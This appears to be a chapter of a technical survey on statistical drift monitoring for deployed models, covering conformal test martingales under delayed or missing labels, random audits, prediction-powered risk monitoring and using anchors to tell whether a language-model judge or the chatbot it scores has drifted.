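An operator can test for this problem before deployment by splitting old inputs at random into two groups and training the classifier to tell them apart. In Leong's version of this test, the classifier for one set of embeddings reached 94% accuracy on its training prompts but did no better than chance on held-out ones. It gave 30% of the calibration prompts the minimum weight, although there was no shift to correct.

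## How can labels that arrive late be added to the test?

Most of the label martingales described so far received each label together with its input. In deployment, labels can arrive much later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports lags of several days for most card payments, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. Solozobov gives 30 to 180 days for fraud. A conformal test can use late labels and keep its false-alarm guarantee, but how it should do so depends on what determines the lag.

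### Fixed lags

Suppose every label arrives a fixed number of observations after its input. The monitor stores each input until its label arrives, then computes the p-value and bets as usual. The lag doesn't change the p-values, so the wealth takes the same values, only later, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The total detection delay is the label lag plus the delay the test would have without the lag.

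In the Wine Quality experiment of Vovk and colleagues, the label-free score raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines, and the best label-based score after 55. If each grade arrived 500 wines late, the label-based alarm would come at the 555th red wine, 526 wines after the label-free one. A better score would do little to shorten the delay. Switching from the random forest's signed error to the neural network's would cut the total delay from 570 wines to 555, while getting the grades 10% sooner would cut it by 50 wines.

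Retraining also has to wait for labels. When the input alarm sounds at the 29th red wine, the first red-wine grade will not arrive for another 472 wines. Late labels also harm models that learn continuously from the stream. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) cites an experiment in which a fixed lag of 1,000 observations clearly reduced the performance of two such models. If the operator replaces the model while labels are outstanding, the monitor should keep computing its scores with one frozen version of the model.

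By the time a label arrives, the relationship it reflects may have changed again. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures this risk by dividing the lag by the number of observations the drift takes. At a ratio of 0.25, a label arrives before the new relationship has replaced the one that produced it, while at a ratio of 2 it arrives after the old relationship has disappeared. A label martingale is valid in both cases, but its alarm may be about a shift that is already over. If 200 red wines passed through the stream and white wines then returned, a label alarm at the 555th wine, counting from the first red one, would come 355 wines after the last red one.

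### Random lags

Labels often arrive out of order. The test is still valid if the lags are independent of the data, meaning that neither the input nor the label affects how long the label takes to arrive. Under exchangeability every ordering of the observations is equally probable, so the observations are still exchangeable when reordered by such lags. The monitor can rank and bet on each observation when its label arrives, and the p-values are still independent and uniform. This also holds if some labels never arrive, as long as the missing ones are determined at random, independently of the data.

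After a shift, random lags mix labels from before and after the change. This weakens each new piece of evidence, but some evidence arrives early. Suppose a gambler has a wealth of 1 when the shift occurs, always bets on small p-values with e = −1, and gets a p-value of 0.05 for every shifted observation. The table compares a fixed lag of 500 with lags spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. The figures for random lags are approximate.

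| Lag | Order in which the monitor reads the labels | Inputs from shift to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 500 | Input order | 513 |
| Random, average 500 | Order of arrival | About 290 |
| Random, average 500 | Input order | Just under 1,000 |

Putting the labels back into input order is a serious mistake when the lags are independent of the data, because one late label delays the use of all the labels behind it.

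### When the outcome determines the lag

A bank can usually identify a fraudulent payment sooner than it can confirm that a payment was legitimate. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 card payments a day, of which 2% are fraudulent. Customers report each fraud after 10 days, and the bank labels a payment legitimate if nobody has disputed it within 60 days. The monitor starts with a fully labelled calibration set of older payments and reads new labels as they arrive.

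No new labels arrive for the first 10 days. For the next 50 days, 20 labels arrive each day, all for frauds. Suppose the score is the prediction error, and the model gives no payment a fraud probability above 50%. Every fraud then has a larger error than every legitimate payment, so each new p-value is at most about 0.02. The Simple Jumper, starting from 1, passes 100 at the 15th label, on the first day that labels arrive, even though nothing about the payments has changed.

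After day 60, the daily labels settle at 20 frauds and 980 legitimate payments, which is the correct mix. But the bias returns whenever the volume changes. If the number of payments doubles overnight, daily fraud labels double 10 days later, while daily legitimate labels stay the same for another 50 days. During those 50 days, 3.9% of the arriving labels are frauds, although the true rate is still 2%.

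Estimates based on recent payments are biased even when the volume is steady. Of the payments made in the last 90 days, the bank has labels for 1,600 frauds and 29,400 legitimate payments, so the apparent fraud rate is 5.2%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, make the same distinction for performance estimates. The estimate is only out of date if the lag depends on neither the model nor the label, but if the lag depends on the label, the class that is confirmed first is over-represented.

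The simplest remedy is to hold every label for as long as the slowest outcome takes to become certain. The lag is then fixed instead of depending on the outcome, which restores the guarantee. The bank would wait 60 days before using any label, including those for frauds it already knows about. The test on the veterans' health score would not use an admission from the second week until day 90.

A quicker option is to test whether each patient has an event within 14 days. This label is known for every patient after two weeks, so a martingale based on it has a fixed lag of 14 days instead of 90. The martingale can't detect a change that affects only later events, and it may raise an alarm if hospitals start to report admissions faster.

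The model can also affect how late a label arrives. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a system in which investigators check a limited number of the model's alerts and return those labels quickly, while the labels of other transactions arrive later. The earliest labels then come from the transactions the model rated most suspicious. Reading the labels in order of arrival would break exchangeability, as it does for the bank.

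### Combining evidence from inputs and labels

WATCH runs an input martingale and a label martingale side by side, and an operator who does the same needs to limit the probability of a false alarm from either one. Dividing the allowed probability between them always works, as it does with several input scores, however late the labels arrive. For a total of 1%, each martingale raises an alarm at 200 instead of 100, which delays detection by about two more observations if the martingale grows by 45% per step.

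Averaging or multiplying the wealths of the input and label martingales could make better use of moderate evidence from both. But each martingale is fair only to a gambler who sees nothing but its own p-values. This restriction is deliberate because, as Hallberg Szabadváry notes, a martingale that is fair to someone who sees the full data never changes in value.

Someone who sees both can profit without any shift. Unusual wines, for example, tend to have large prediction errors, so a small input p-value makes a small label p-value more likely. In the extreme case the two p-values are always equal. If both gamblers then bet on small values with e = −1, the product of their factors averages

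∫₀¹ (1.5 − p)² dp ≈ 1.083

The product of the wealths therefore grows by 8.3% per step on average when nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality no longer limits its false alarms.

Averaging the two wealths also fails, though less obviously. The average has a mean of 1 at any time fixed in advance, but the time of an alarm depends on the data. Choe and Ramdas showed with their stream of zeros and ones that even a single conformal martingale can have a mean above 1 if the decision to stop uses information that its gambler lacks. An average that includes such a martingale is therefore not guaranteed to have a mean of at most 1 when the alarm sounds.

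They also explain why dividing the budget escapes the problem. The guarantee that wealth reaches c with probability at most 1/c describes the whole path of the wealth, so it holds whatever else an observer knows. A guarantee about average wealth at the moment of stopping depends on the information used to decide when to stop. Their repair, the adjuster described earlier, builds on the first kind of guarantee. The default version converts a peak wealth of m into

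A(m) = (m − 1 − ln m) / (ln m)²

The adjuster converts a peak of 1,000 to about 21 and a peak of 10,000 to about 118. In the example with zeros and ones, it reduced the conformal martingale's mean at the stopping time from 1.39 to 0.60.

This repair delays a simple alarm. If only one of two martingales grows, it must reach about 19,500 to bring the adjusted average to 100, whereas a divided budget requires it to reach only 200. At 45% growth per step, the higher threshold takes about 12 more observations to reach. The adjusted average is more useful as a running record of evidence, since it depends on peaks and doesn't fall when the wealth does.

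Choe and Ramdas used the repair to test whether days with large price movements occur at random. They combined a conformal martingale with a test for dependence between successive days, using data from 2019 to 2023. For the S&P 500 index, the dependence test responded more strongly than the conformal martingale in March 2020, while the martingale had the stronger response in 2022. The combined evidence grew in both periods.

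They also use it to compare two forecasters who predict an outcome several days ahead. With a two-day horizon, for example, one test covers the forecasts made on odd days and another covers those made on even days. Each test then receives one outcome before betting on the next. Because the two tests update at different times, they use different information, and both must be adjusted before they can be averaged. By the same logic, a weekly model whose outcomes take 13 weeks to arrive would need 13 such tests.

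### Vovk's interleaved p-values

Adjusters become unnecessary if the two sets of p-values are independent of each other by construction. Vovk achieved this in his 2020 work on concept shift, which he defines as a change in P(x | y). He computes two p-values for each observation:

- The label p-value uses a score that depends only on the label, and ranks it among all observations so far.
- The within-label p-value ranks the full observation only among those with the same label.

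He proved that if the observations are exchangeable, the interleaved label and within-label p-values are independent and uniform. Each p-value needs its own random number to break ties, and the scores must treat all observations symmetrically.

The bag of tiles from the first section shows why. Suppose Bill knows all the observations in the bag but not their order. He first learns only the label of the last tile. Every tile is equally likely to have been last, so the label p-value is uniform. He then learns which of the tiles with that label it was. Each of them is equally likely, so the within-label p-value is also uniform, whatever the label p-value was. The remaining tiles are still in random order, so the same argument applies to the last of them.

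Multiplying a martingale that bets on the label p-values by one that bets on the within-label p-values therefore gives another martingale. The first factor measures evidence that the label frequencies have changed, and the second measures evidence that observations with the same label look different than before.

Vovk tried this on the 9,298 postal digits, where an ordinary conformal martingale had ended above 10¹⁸. With the same type of score, the within-label martingale reached about 10¹⁰. It rose over the last 2,007 images, which originally formed a separate test set. The label martingale ended higher than the ordinary one, so a change in how often each digit occurs is enough to explain the original result. The product of the label and within-label martingales was therefore above roughly 10²⁸. A different score for the within-label martingale raised the product to 5.16 × 10⁴³.

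These figures show that the digits are not exchangeable, but they overstate the method's power. Vovk chose the betting parameters because they had worked well on this dataset, and he compared several scores on it. His code also used the same random seed for both sets of p-values, which violates a condition of the theorem. He argues that this hardly matters here, because the seed has little effect on the results.

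### A version for late labels

Vovk's label p-values require the label immediately, but he notes that his theorem also holds if any other feature with finitely many values replaces the label. The monitor could use a feature it knows immediately, such as the model's predicted class, and the true label could then enter through the within-category p-value. The following version is derived from his theorem and is not a published method, so no experiments show how well it works.

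1. Before the test starts, choose a category that depends only on the input, and give each category a fixed score. Also fix a score for labelled pairs, such as the prediction error.
2. When an input arrives, rank its category score among those of all inputs so far. This gives the category p-value.
3. When its label arrives, rank the pair's score among the labelled pairs in the same category. This gives the within-category p-value.
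4. Bet on each p-value as it arrives, and multiply the two wealths.

To see why this is valid, suppose we know the category of every observation in advance. This determines the category p-values, apart from the random tie-breaks. Under exchangeability, the order of the observations within each category is still completely random, so the within-category p-values are independent and uniform whatever the categories are. They are therefore also independent of the category p-values. If the lags are independent of the data, the arrival times give no information about the p-values either. Each p-value is then uniform given all those that arrived before it, so Ville's inequality applies to the product.

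The toy hospital example shows how the evidence is divided. Here the category is whether the patient had a recent hospital stay, and each label arrives 500 patients after its input. The table gives the number of patients from the shift until the evidence reaches 100 to 1. These numbers are for large pools and a gambler who already knows the best bets, so real delays would be longer.

| Shift | Category martingale | Within-category martingale | Product |
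|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 44 | Never | 44 |
| Label | 550 | 663 | 511 |
| Concept | Never | 625 | 625 |

The product helps most with the label shift, which affects both kinds of p-value. The category martingale has almost reached 100 by the time the first labels arrive, and about 11 labels provide the remaining evidence needed for an alarm. With a divided budget, the alarm would come after about 632 patients.

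But the product can also do worse than the within-category martingale alone. In a concept shift, the category martingale gains nothing from its bets, and the Simple Jumper typically loses about 0.4% per quiet step, which leaves about 0.13 of its wealth after 500 inputs. The within-category martingale would then have to reach about 740 to bring the product to 100. A safer choice is to split the starting money equally among the category martingale, the within-category martingale and their product. All three are fair to someone who sees both sets of p-values, so their average needs no adjuster, and any one of them can trigger the alarm by reaching 300.

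The within-category martingale is also useful on its own, because it doesn't require the categories to be exchangeable. Vovk gives the example of handwritten letters in an English text. The letter q is almost always followed by u, but the different ways the writer forms an "a" may still be exchangeable. Similarly, when a service's predicted classes follow a daily cycle, the category martingale would raise nuisance alarms, but the within-category martingale would keep its guarantee if the observations within each class were exchangeable.

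#### What the construction can't separate

An alarm from the within-category martingale doesn't prove that P(y | x) has changed. Suppose the patients whom the model classes as low-risk are half young, with a 2% risk, and half old, with a 12% risk. The event rate in this class is 7%. If the old patients' share rises to 80%, the rate becomes 10%, although the risk in each age group is unchanged. If the share of patients classed as low-risk stays the same, the category martingale stays flat, so the pattern of alarms looks like a concept shift even though the cause is a covariate shift within one category.

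Finer categories reduce this confusion. The category could combine the predicted class with an age group, or with a range of nearest-neighbour distances. But each category then has fewer labelled pairs for comparison, which slows detection. An operator could instead run a more sensitive input martingale alongside the within-category one and divide the budget between them. Multiplying their wealths would not be safe, because the two sets of p-values would generally not be independent.

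The construction doesn't handle lags that depend on the outcome. If frauds in a category get their labels before legitimate payments do, the within-category p-values are biased, and the bank still has to wait 60 days.

Lags that depend only on the category are a milder problem. Suppose the category is whether a payment triggered an alert, and investigators label all alerts within a week and all other payments within two months. The monitor compares alerts only with other alerts, so the within-category p-values are still independent and uniform. But label arrival times now reveal the categories of earlier payments, and a conformal gambler must not have that kind of information. The product of the martingales is therefore no longer guaranteed to be fair. Each martingale is valid on its own, so a divided budget still works. If investigators start with the most suspicious alerts, even the within-category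 p-values are no longer guaranteed to be independent and uniform.

### Drift systems designed for late labels

Other systems combine early signals from inputs with late labels, mostly without a comparable guarantee. In *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, Xu and Klabjan (2020) monitor six quantities for each batch of data. Four need no labels: the model's uncertainty, the distance between old and new feature distributions, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the fit of a density model. The other two, a moving average of past errors and the size of the gradients that the new labels would produce, are available only after the lag.

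For each quantity, the system issues a warning when the running average rises two standard deviations above its earlier minimum, and signals drift at three. A vote among the six decides whether to retrain on the batches collected since the warning. Xu and Klabjan report that the system consistently outperformed other detectors, but the deviation limits are rules of thumb, with no bound on false alarms. A simple majority vote would also miss any pure concept shift, because only the two label-based quantities can respond to one and they would always be outnumbered by the other four. Xu and Klabjan use a modified vote, which may reduce this problem.

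*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses how to respond to drift. The system uses changes in embeddings, entropy and calibration to estimate the probabilities of four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift and a shift confined to a subgroup. A separate safety check uses late labels to compute an upper bound on the model's recent error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, the system stops acting on the model's predictions, hands cases to a fallback such as human review, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model.

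The system was tested with a label lag of 50 steps on tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet) and a synthetic stream. The table gives the number of safety violations, with the recovery time in brackets.

| Stream | Alarms only | Full system without the safety check | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 46 (210) | 7 (98) | 0 (62) |
| DomainNet | 63 (260) | 11 (141) | 1 (88) |
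| Synthetic | 52 (185) | 8 (84) | 0 (58) |

The safety check raised the operating cost on Camelyon17 from 18.7 to 24.6 units, compared with 3.2 for only raising alarms. The full system detected drift after 15 to 24 steps, well before any labels from after the change could arrive. The early warnings must therefore have come mainly from the unlabelled signals, which have no limit on false alarms.

If the system picks the labelled cases at random, there is a 95% probability that the error bound is correct at every step of the run. This limits the risk of missing a dangerous rise in errors, but not the risk of unnecessary interventions, which are likely when labels are scarce. With 50 labels, the standard bound for a single look (Hoeffding's inequality) adds about 17 percentage points to the observed error rate, and a bound that holds at every step has to add more. A model with an observed error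 rate of 5% would therefore fail the 20% limit.

Prati and de Faria count each unlabelled case using the model's calibrated class probabilities, then replace this estimate when the true label arrives. For example, a payment with a predicted fraud probability of 30% counts as 0.3 of a fraud and 0.7 of a legitimate payment. The calibration relies on labels that have already arrived, so it lags behind the stream and inherits any bias caused by delays that depend on the outcome. On some real datasets, the method recovered the model's recall, the share of true cases that it finds. The correction was only partial for precision and for specificity, the share of negative cases that the model correctly identifies.

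Their drift detector monitors recall and specificity instead of the overall error rate, because a change in class frequencies alone affects neither. In their experiments, it raised no excess false alarms under label shift, while detectors based on the error rate did. They calibrated the alarm thresholds to control the false-alarm rate over a whole run, but this doesn't guarantee the same rate on a different stream.

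Late labels also make such estimates unavailable for rare classes. If a class makes up 2% of a stream, Prati and de Faria's formula requires a window of 228 observations plus the lag, or 728 with a lag of 500, for a 99% chance of including at least one labelled case of that class. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. In a simulation without lag, where two classes that each made up about 8% of the stream arrived in bursts, 57.6% of 60-observation windows contained no case of a given class. If cases had arrived independently, less than 1% of windows would have contained none.

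## What can be done when most labels never arrive?

Waiting doesn't help when most labels never come. Nobody checks most of a chatbot's answers, for example, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A monitor then needs a substitute for the missing labels. It can estimate the model's errors from the inputs, pay experts to label a small sample of cases (an audit), or use another model as a judge.

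| Substitute | New human labels | Main assumption | Response to a pure concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimator trained on old labels | None | The estimator's false flags don't become more common | None |
| Random audits combined with estimated losses | A few, throughout deployment | The audited cases are a random sample, or the operator knows each case's chance of selection | An alarm, after enough audits |
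| Another model as judge | A fixed set, labelled once | The judge is accurate on new cases | None, unless the judge has newer information |

Most of these methods test whether the model's loss has risen, not whether the data are exchangeable. Audits also work only when labels can be bought, and no expert can tell the Veterans Health Administration today which patients will enter hospital in the next 90 days.

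### Estimating errors from old labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the loss to streams without labels. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. The simplest monitor, which tracks the mean of these estimates, fails when they are poor, so they propose a quantile detector that requires only that inputs with larger errors usually get larger estimates.

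1. Train the error estimator on labelled data that the deployed model did not learn from.
2. On further labelled data, choose one threshold that separates large true errors from small ones and another that separates large estimates from small ones. The monitor flags a case if its estimate is above the second threshold. Among the pairs for which fewer than 20% of flagged cases have small errors, pick the pair that flags the most large errors.
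3. After deployment, track the share of inputs that the monitor flags. Subtract the share of false flags in the old data and a margin for sampling error.
4. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds an upper bound on the share of correct flags in the old data.

Suppose the monitor flagged 10% of the old cases, 8% correctly and 2% falsely. The table leaves out the sampling margins.

| | Old data | Harmful covariate shift | Pure concept shift |
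|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Flagged cases minus 2% | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| True share of large errors | 12% | 20% | 50% |

The covariate shift brings in more inputs of a kind the model handles badly, so the flagged share rises. In the concept shift, the model starts making large errors on half of all cases, but the flagged share doesn't change. The estimator is a fixed function of the input, so it has the same general limit as other input monitors.

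The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of all cases that are false flags does not rise after deployment. An influx of inputs that look difficult but the model handles well would break this assumption. In the experiments, the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the share had often risen by less than one percentage point, which an operator could allow for by adding a small tolerance to the alarm rule.

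Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of shift. For the first, they trained models on four datasets after removing most of the cases on one side of a feature's median, or a whole category, and then gradually brought those cases back. This produced 7,273 shifts. For the second, they trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data and applied it to other states and years. The mean detector in the table tracks the average estimated error.

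| Shift | Detector | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing groups return | Quantile | 83% | 11% |
| Missing groups return | Mean | 67% | 41% |
| Other states and years | Quantile | 48% | 1.9% |
| Other states and years | Mean | 1% | 19% |

The quantile detector performed this well even though its estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors on the four datasets. But the first kind of shift suits it, because its estimators had been trained on labelled examples of the groups that later returned. On the census data, the detector missed half of the harmful shifts.

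Neither experiment isolated a pure concept shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) did, using a different label-free detector that monitors a model for tabular data. The experiment swapped the class labels without changing the inputs, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, the detector's ability to tell shifted from unshifted data, scored from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. The imitation error that *STUDD* monitors is also insensitive to this kind of shift.

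Label-free detectors also can't measure how much performance has fallen, as *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes in a discussion of health AI. Measuring the fall requires some new labels.

### Correcting the estimates with random audits

A small random sample of audited cases shows how far the estimated losses are from the true ones, and the monitor can then correct the estimates for all the other cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues build a sequential test on this idea in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, published in February 2026. They call the method PPRM. In its simplest form, the estimate is

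corrected loss = mean estimated loss on unaudited cases + mean of (true loss − estimated loss) on audited cases

Suppose the mean estimated loss on 10,000 unaudited cases is 0.08. Experts audit 200 other cases and find errors in 28 of them, a true loss of 0.14, while the mean estimated loss on those cases is 0.09. The mean correction is 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05, so the corrected loss is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. The audits alone would have given 0.14. The audited cases seem to be slightly harder than the rest, because their mean estimated loss is higher, and the formula adjusts for this.

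Now suppose a concept shift raises the true loss on the audited cases to 0.30. The estimated losses don't change, but the mean correction rises to 0.21 and the corrected loss to 0.29. The audits supply all the information about the concept shift, and the estimates only reduce the noise.

If the audited and unaudited cases are random samples from the same period, the corrected loss is right on average however bad the estimates are, because the two groups' estimated losses have the same expected value and cancel out on average. Good estimates make the result more precise. The variance formula in the paper implies that, with many unaudited cases, a correlation of 0.5 between true and estimated losses improves precision as much as doing about a third more audits. A correlation of 0.8 improves it as much as doing almost three times as many.

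To get this benefit, the monitor must weight the estimates correctly. PPRM multiplies every estimated loss in the formula by a number η, which it calculates from the previous 60 steps. With η = 0, it uses only the audits. The corrected loss is unbiased for any η that depends only on past data.

PPRM then runs Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test on the corrected losses instead of the true ones. The test still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however poor the estimates are. Like the original test, PPRM is slow to detect harm that begins after a long good period.

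Each step of the experiments supplied one audited case and 15 unaudited ones. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs, and a larger network labelled the unaudited ones. The true loss passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the audits raised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In the second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its loss passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the test that used only the audits.

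The estimates therefore shortened the delay by about 20% in one case and 12% in the other. Better estimates shortened it more. For the language model, the average alarm came at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with labels from the weakest of the five labelling models. These tests allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would make the delays longer.

Poor estimates can also delay an alarm. An ordinary 0–1 loss lies between 0 and 1, but with η = 1 a corrected loss can range from −1 to 2. The lower bound has to allow for this wider range, so PPRM raises an alarm sooner than audits alone only if the estimates reduce the variance enough to compensate.

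### Why auditing only suspicious cases biases the result

Auditing only the cases where the model is least certain can overstate its overall error rate. An operator might prefer this to random audits because most random audits find no errors. Suppose the model is uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 cases and gets half of them wrong. If it gets 5% of the other 9,000 wrong, its overall error rate is 9.5%, but an audit of only the uncertain cases will find a rate of about 50%.

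Adding the estimated losses doesn't remove the bias. If they average 0.40 for suspicious cases and 0.02 for ordinary ones, the overall average is 0.058. Adding the mean correction on suspicious cases, 0.10, gives a corrected loss of 0.158 instead of 0.095.

The remedy is to give every case a known chance of being audited and divide each result by that chance. The table shows the expected numbers if the operator audits half of the suspicious cases and 2% of the ordinary ones.

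| | Cases | Chance of audit | Audits | Errors found | Errors found ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 9 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 680 | 259 | 950 |

The plain average is 259/680, or 38%. The weighted total is 950 errors in 10,000 cases, which gives the correct rate of 9.5%. Weighting can't help if ordinary cases have no chance of being selected, because their error rate could double from 5% to 10% without changing the audit results.

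*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same bias in model evaluation, where researchers choose test questions one at a time from a fixed pool. It corrects the bias with a weighted estimator called LURE. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) add estimated losses to LURE, which makes it more precise and keeps it unbiased. Their confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so they suit periodic evaluations better than an alarm that runs continuously.

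For continuous monitoring, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the correction to the bets themselves. Let g(y) be the factor by which an ordinary bet would multiply the wealth if the label were y, and let ŷ be an estimate of the label. The new factor is

g(ŷ) + (A/π)(g(y) − g(ŷ))

where π is the chance that the monitor audits the case, and A is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A/π averages 1, so the new factor has the same average as g(y). If the original game was fair, the new one is too. The rule for choosing π may depend on the case's input and on all past data, but not on the case's label.

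The bets must also be small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If π = 0.1, g(ŷ) = 1.2 and g(y) = 0.9, an audit would multiply the wealth by 1.2 − 0.3/0.1 = −1.8. Csillag and colleagues prevent this by requiring π to be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest possible values of g. Bets between 0.95 and 1.05 would allow the audit rate to fall to just under 10%, and a lower rate would need smaller bets.

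One experiment tested the method on a model that predicts types of forest cover, with an audit rate of about 0.5%. The limit on the error rate was the model's validation error plus a tolerance. A growing share of the labels was then corrupted, which changes P(y | x) but not the inputs. The corrected test detected the change much sooner than a test that used only the audited cases. A test that treated the estimated losses as true raised an even earlier but false alarm, before the error rate had passed the limit.

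Choosing cases by the model's uncertainty may not be worth the extra effort, though, since it made the alarm only slightly earlier in this experiment. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) studied uncertainty-based selection for estimating an average, and their results favour uniform audits that ignore the model's uncertainty.

### Using another model as the judge

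Companies that run chatbots often have a language model score the answers, because human review of every answer would cost too much. But this judge can change if its provider releases a new version or someone edits its scoring instructions. A fall in the scores could then mean that the chatbot has got worse or that the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with anchors, a fixed set of answers that humans scored before monitoring began. The main experiments use 200 anchors, and the current judge rescores a random one after every fifth new answer. The chatbot can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the human ones.

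The monitor runs two groups of test martingales:

- The system martingales bet that the quality of new answers has fallen. A cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger one scores a random 30%. The monitor combines the two with Csillag and colleagues' formula, treating the strong judge's scores as true labels.
- The anchor martingales bet that the gap between the strong judge and the human scores has grown or shrunk.

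If the anchor martingales raise an alarm first, or within 300 answers after a system alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If the system martingales raise an alarm first and the anchor martingales don't follow within 300 answers, the verdict is that the chatbot has got worse. Each group of martingales has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the 300th. Of the two datasets, HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants and TL;DR contains summaries. The table gives the number of correct verdicts in 60 runs. When both the judge and the system changed, Li counted "judge" as correct.

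| What changed | Correct verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No alarm | 58 | 58 |
| Quality of the answers | System | 41 | 56 |
| Judge's version (more lenient) | Judge | 60 | 50 |
| Judge's instructions (stricter) | Judge | 57 | 60 |
| Both instructions and quality | Judge | 53 | 60 |

The false-alarm rate was about 3%, well within the limits. A standard test on a rolling window of anchor scores, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams. With the stricter instructions, Li's monitor wrongly identified the system as the cause in 10 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs and none of the TL;DR runs. The more lenient instructions were an easier test of attribution, because higher scores can't trigger an alarm about falling quality.

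The anchors must reveal a change in the judge before it distorts the other test's result. In a simulation with a sudden drop in the judge's scores, 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 answers were not enough, and the monitor attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which only the judge had changed. Detection was slow even with 200 anchors, taking a median of about 500 answers for the change of version on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The full monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer.

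Finding that the judge has changed doesn't rule out a change in the chatbot. Li also warns that the human scores can become outdated if people's standards change.

A more basic limit is that the anchors test whether the judge has changed, not whether it is accurate on new cases. Suppose a tax rule changes and the chatbot keeps giving the old answer. If the judge also relies on the old rule, it will keep approving that answer and its scores on the anchors will stay the same, so neither group of martingales will detect the error. A judge that can look up the current rule might detect it, and a human auditor who knows the rule would.

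### Letting an input alarm raise the audit rate

An operator who can audit only 1% of cases can use an input alarm to concentrate those audits when labels are likely to be most useful. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses the inputs to choose when to obtain labels, but bases the final alarm only on the labels. A harmless input shift then leads to extra audits but can't by itself count as evidence of harm.

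The test bets that the model's error rate has risen above a limit τ. An unaudited case leaves the wealth unchanged, and an audited case multiplies it by

1 + λ(L − τ)

where L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and λ is between 0 and 1/τ. The condition that keeps the test valid is that the monitor must decide whether to audit a case before the case arrives, using only earlier inputs and audit results. If the chance of an error on the next case, given everything that has happened so far, is at most τ, the factor then averages at most 1. An input shift can increase the number of bets but can't make them favourable.

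This argument fails if the decision to audit a case depends on the case itself. Suppose the limit is 12% and the model's overall error rate is 9.5%. If the monitor audits only suspicious cases, half of which are errors, a bet with λ = 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.38 on average, and the monitor would soon raise a false alarm. An operator who wants to target individual cases has to use selection probabilities, as in Csillag and colleagues' formula.

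The test also needs the limit to apply at every step, not just on average. Suppose the error rate is 5% by day and 15% at night, and only night-time inputs trigger audits. The audited error rate will be 15%, although the overall average is 10%. If the limit is 12%, the resulting alarm is correct when the limit applies at every step but false when it applies only to the average.

The number of audits may also depend on earlier audit results. Lamaakal and colleagues let their safety check keep requesting labels until it has enough evidence. This is valid if the check draws cases uniformly from a recent window and the draw doesn't depend on labels it hasn't received yet. If errors take longer to confirm than correct predictions, the operator also has to hold back the results until both the errors and the correct predictions are confirmed.

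Cao's trigger compares the average input in each block of cases with the old average, and if the difference is large, the monitor audits every case in the next block. Cao tested it on models of income and commuting time, trained on census data from California and applied to other states, and compared it with rules that raise the audit rate only when earlier audits look bad. A hybrid rule combines the input trigger with one of these rules. In the table, "missed" means no alarm within 200,000 cases. The last two columns come from an experiment that made the model's error rate rise without changing the inputs.

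| Task and normal audit rate | Mean delay with input trigger | Best label-only rule | Input trigger, inputs unchanged | Hybrid, inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 153 of 500 missed | 0 missed |
| Income, 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times as long | 458 of 500 missed | 4 missed |
| Commuting, 1% | 838–1,029 | 4.4–4.6 times as long | 411 of 500 missed | 0 missed |
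| Commuting, 0.2% | 858–1,051 | 18–19 times as long | 500 of 500 missed | 49 missed |

When the inputs shift, the trigger saves more time at lower audit rates, because a label-only rule may wait hundreds of cases for its next label. But a pure concept shift doesn't trigger it, so some audits must continue when the inputs look normal. In these experiments, the hybrid was almost exactly as fast as the input trigger alone on harmful input shifts, and it detected most of the concept shifts.

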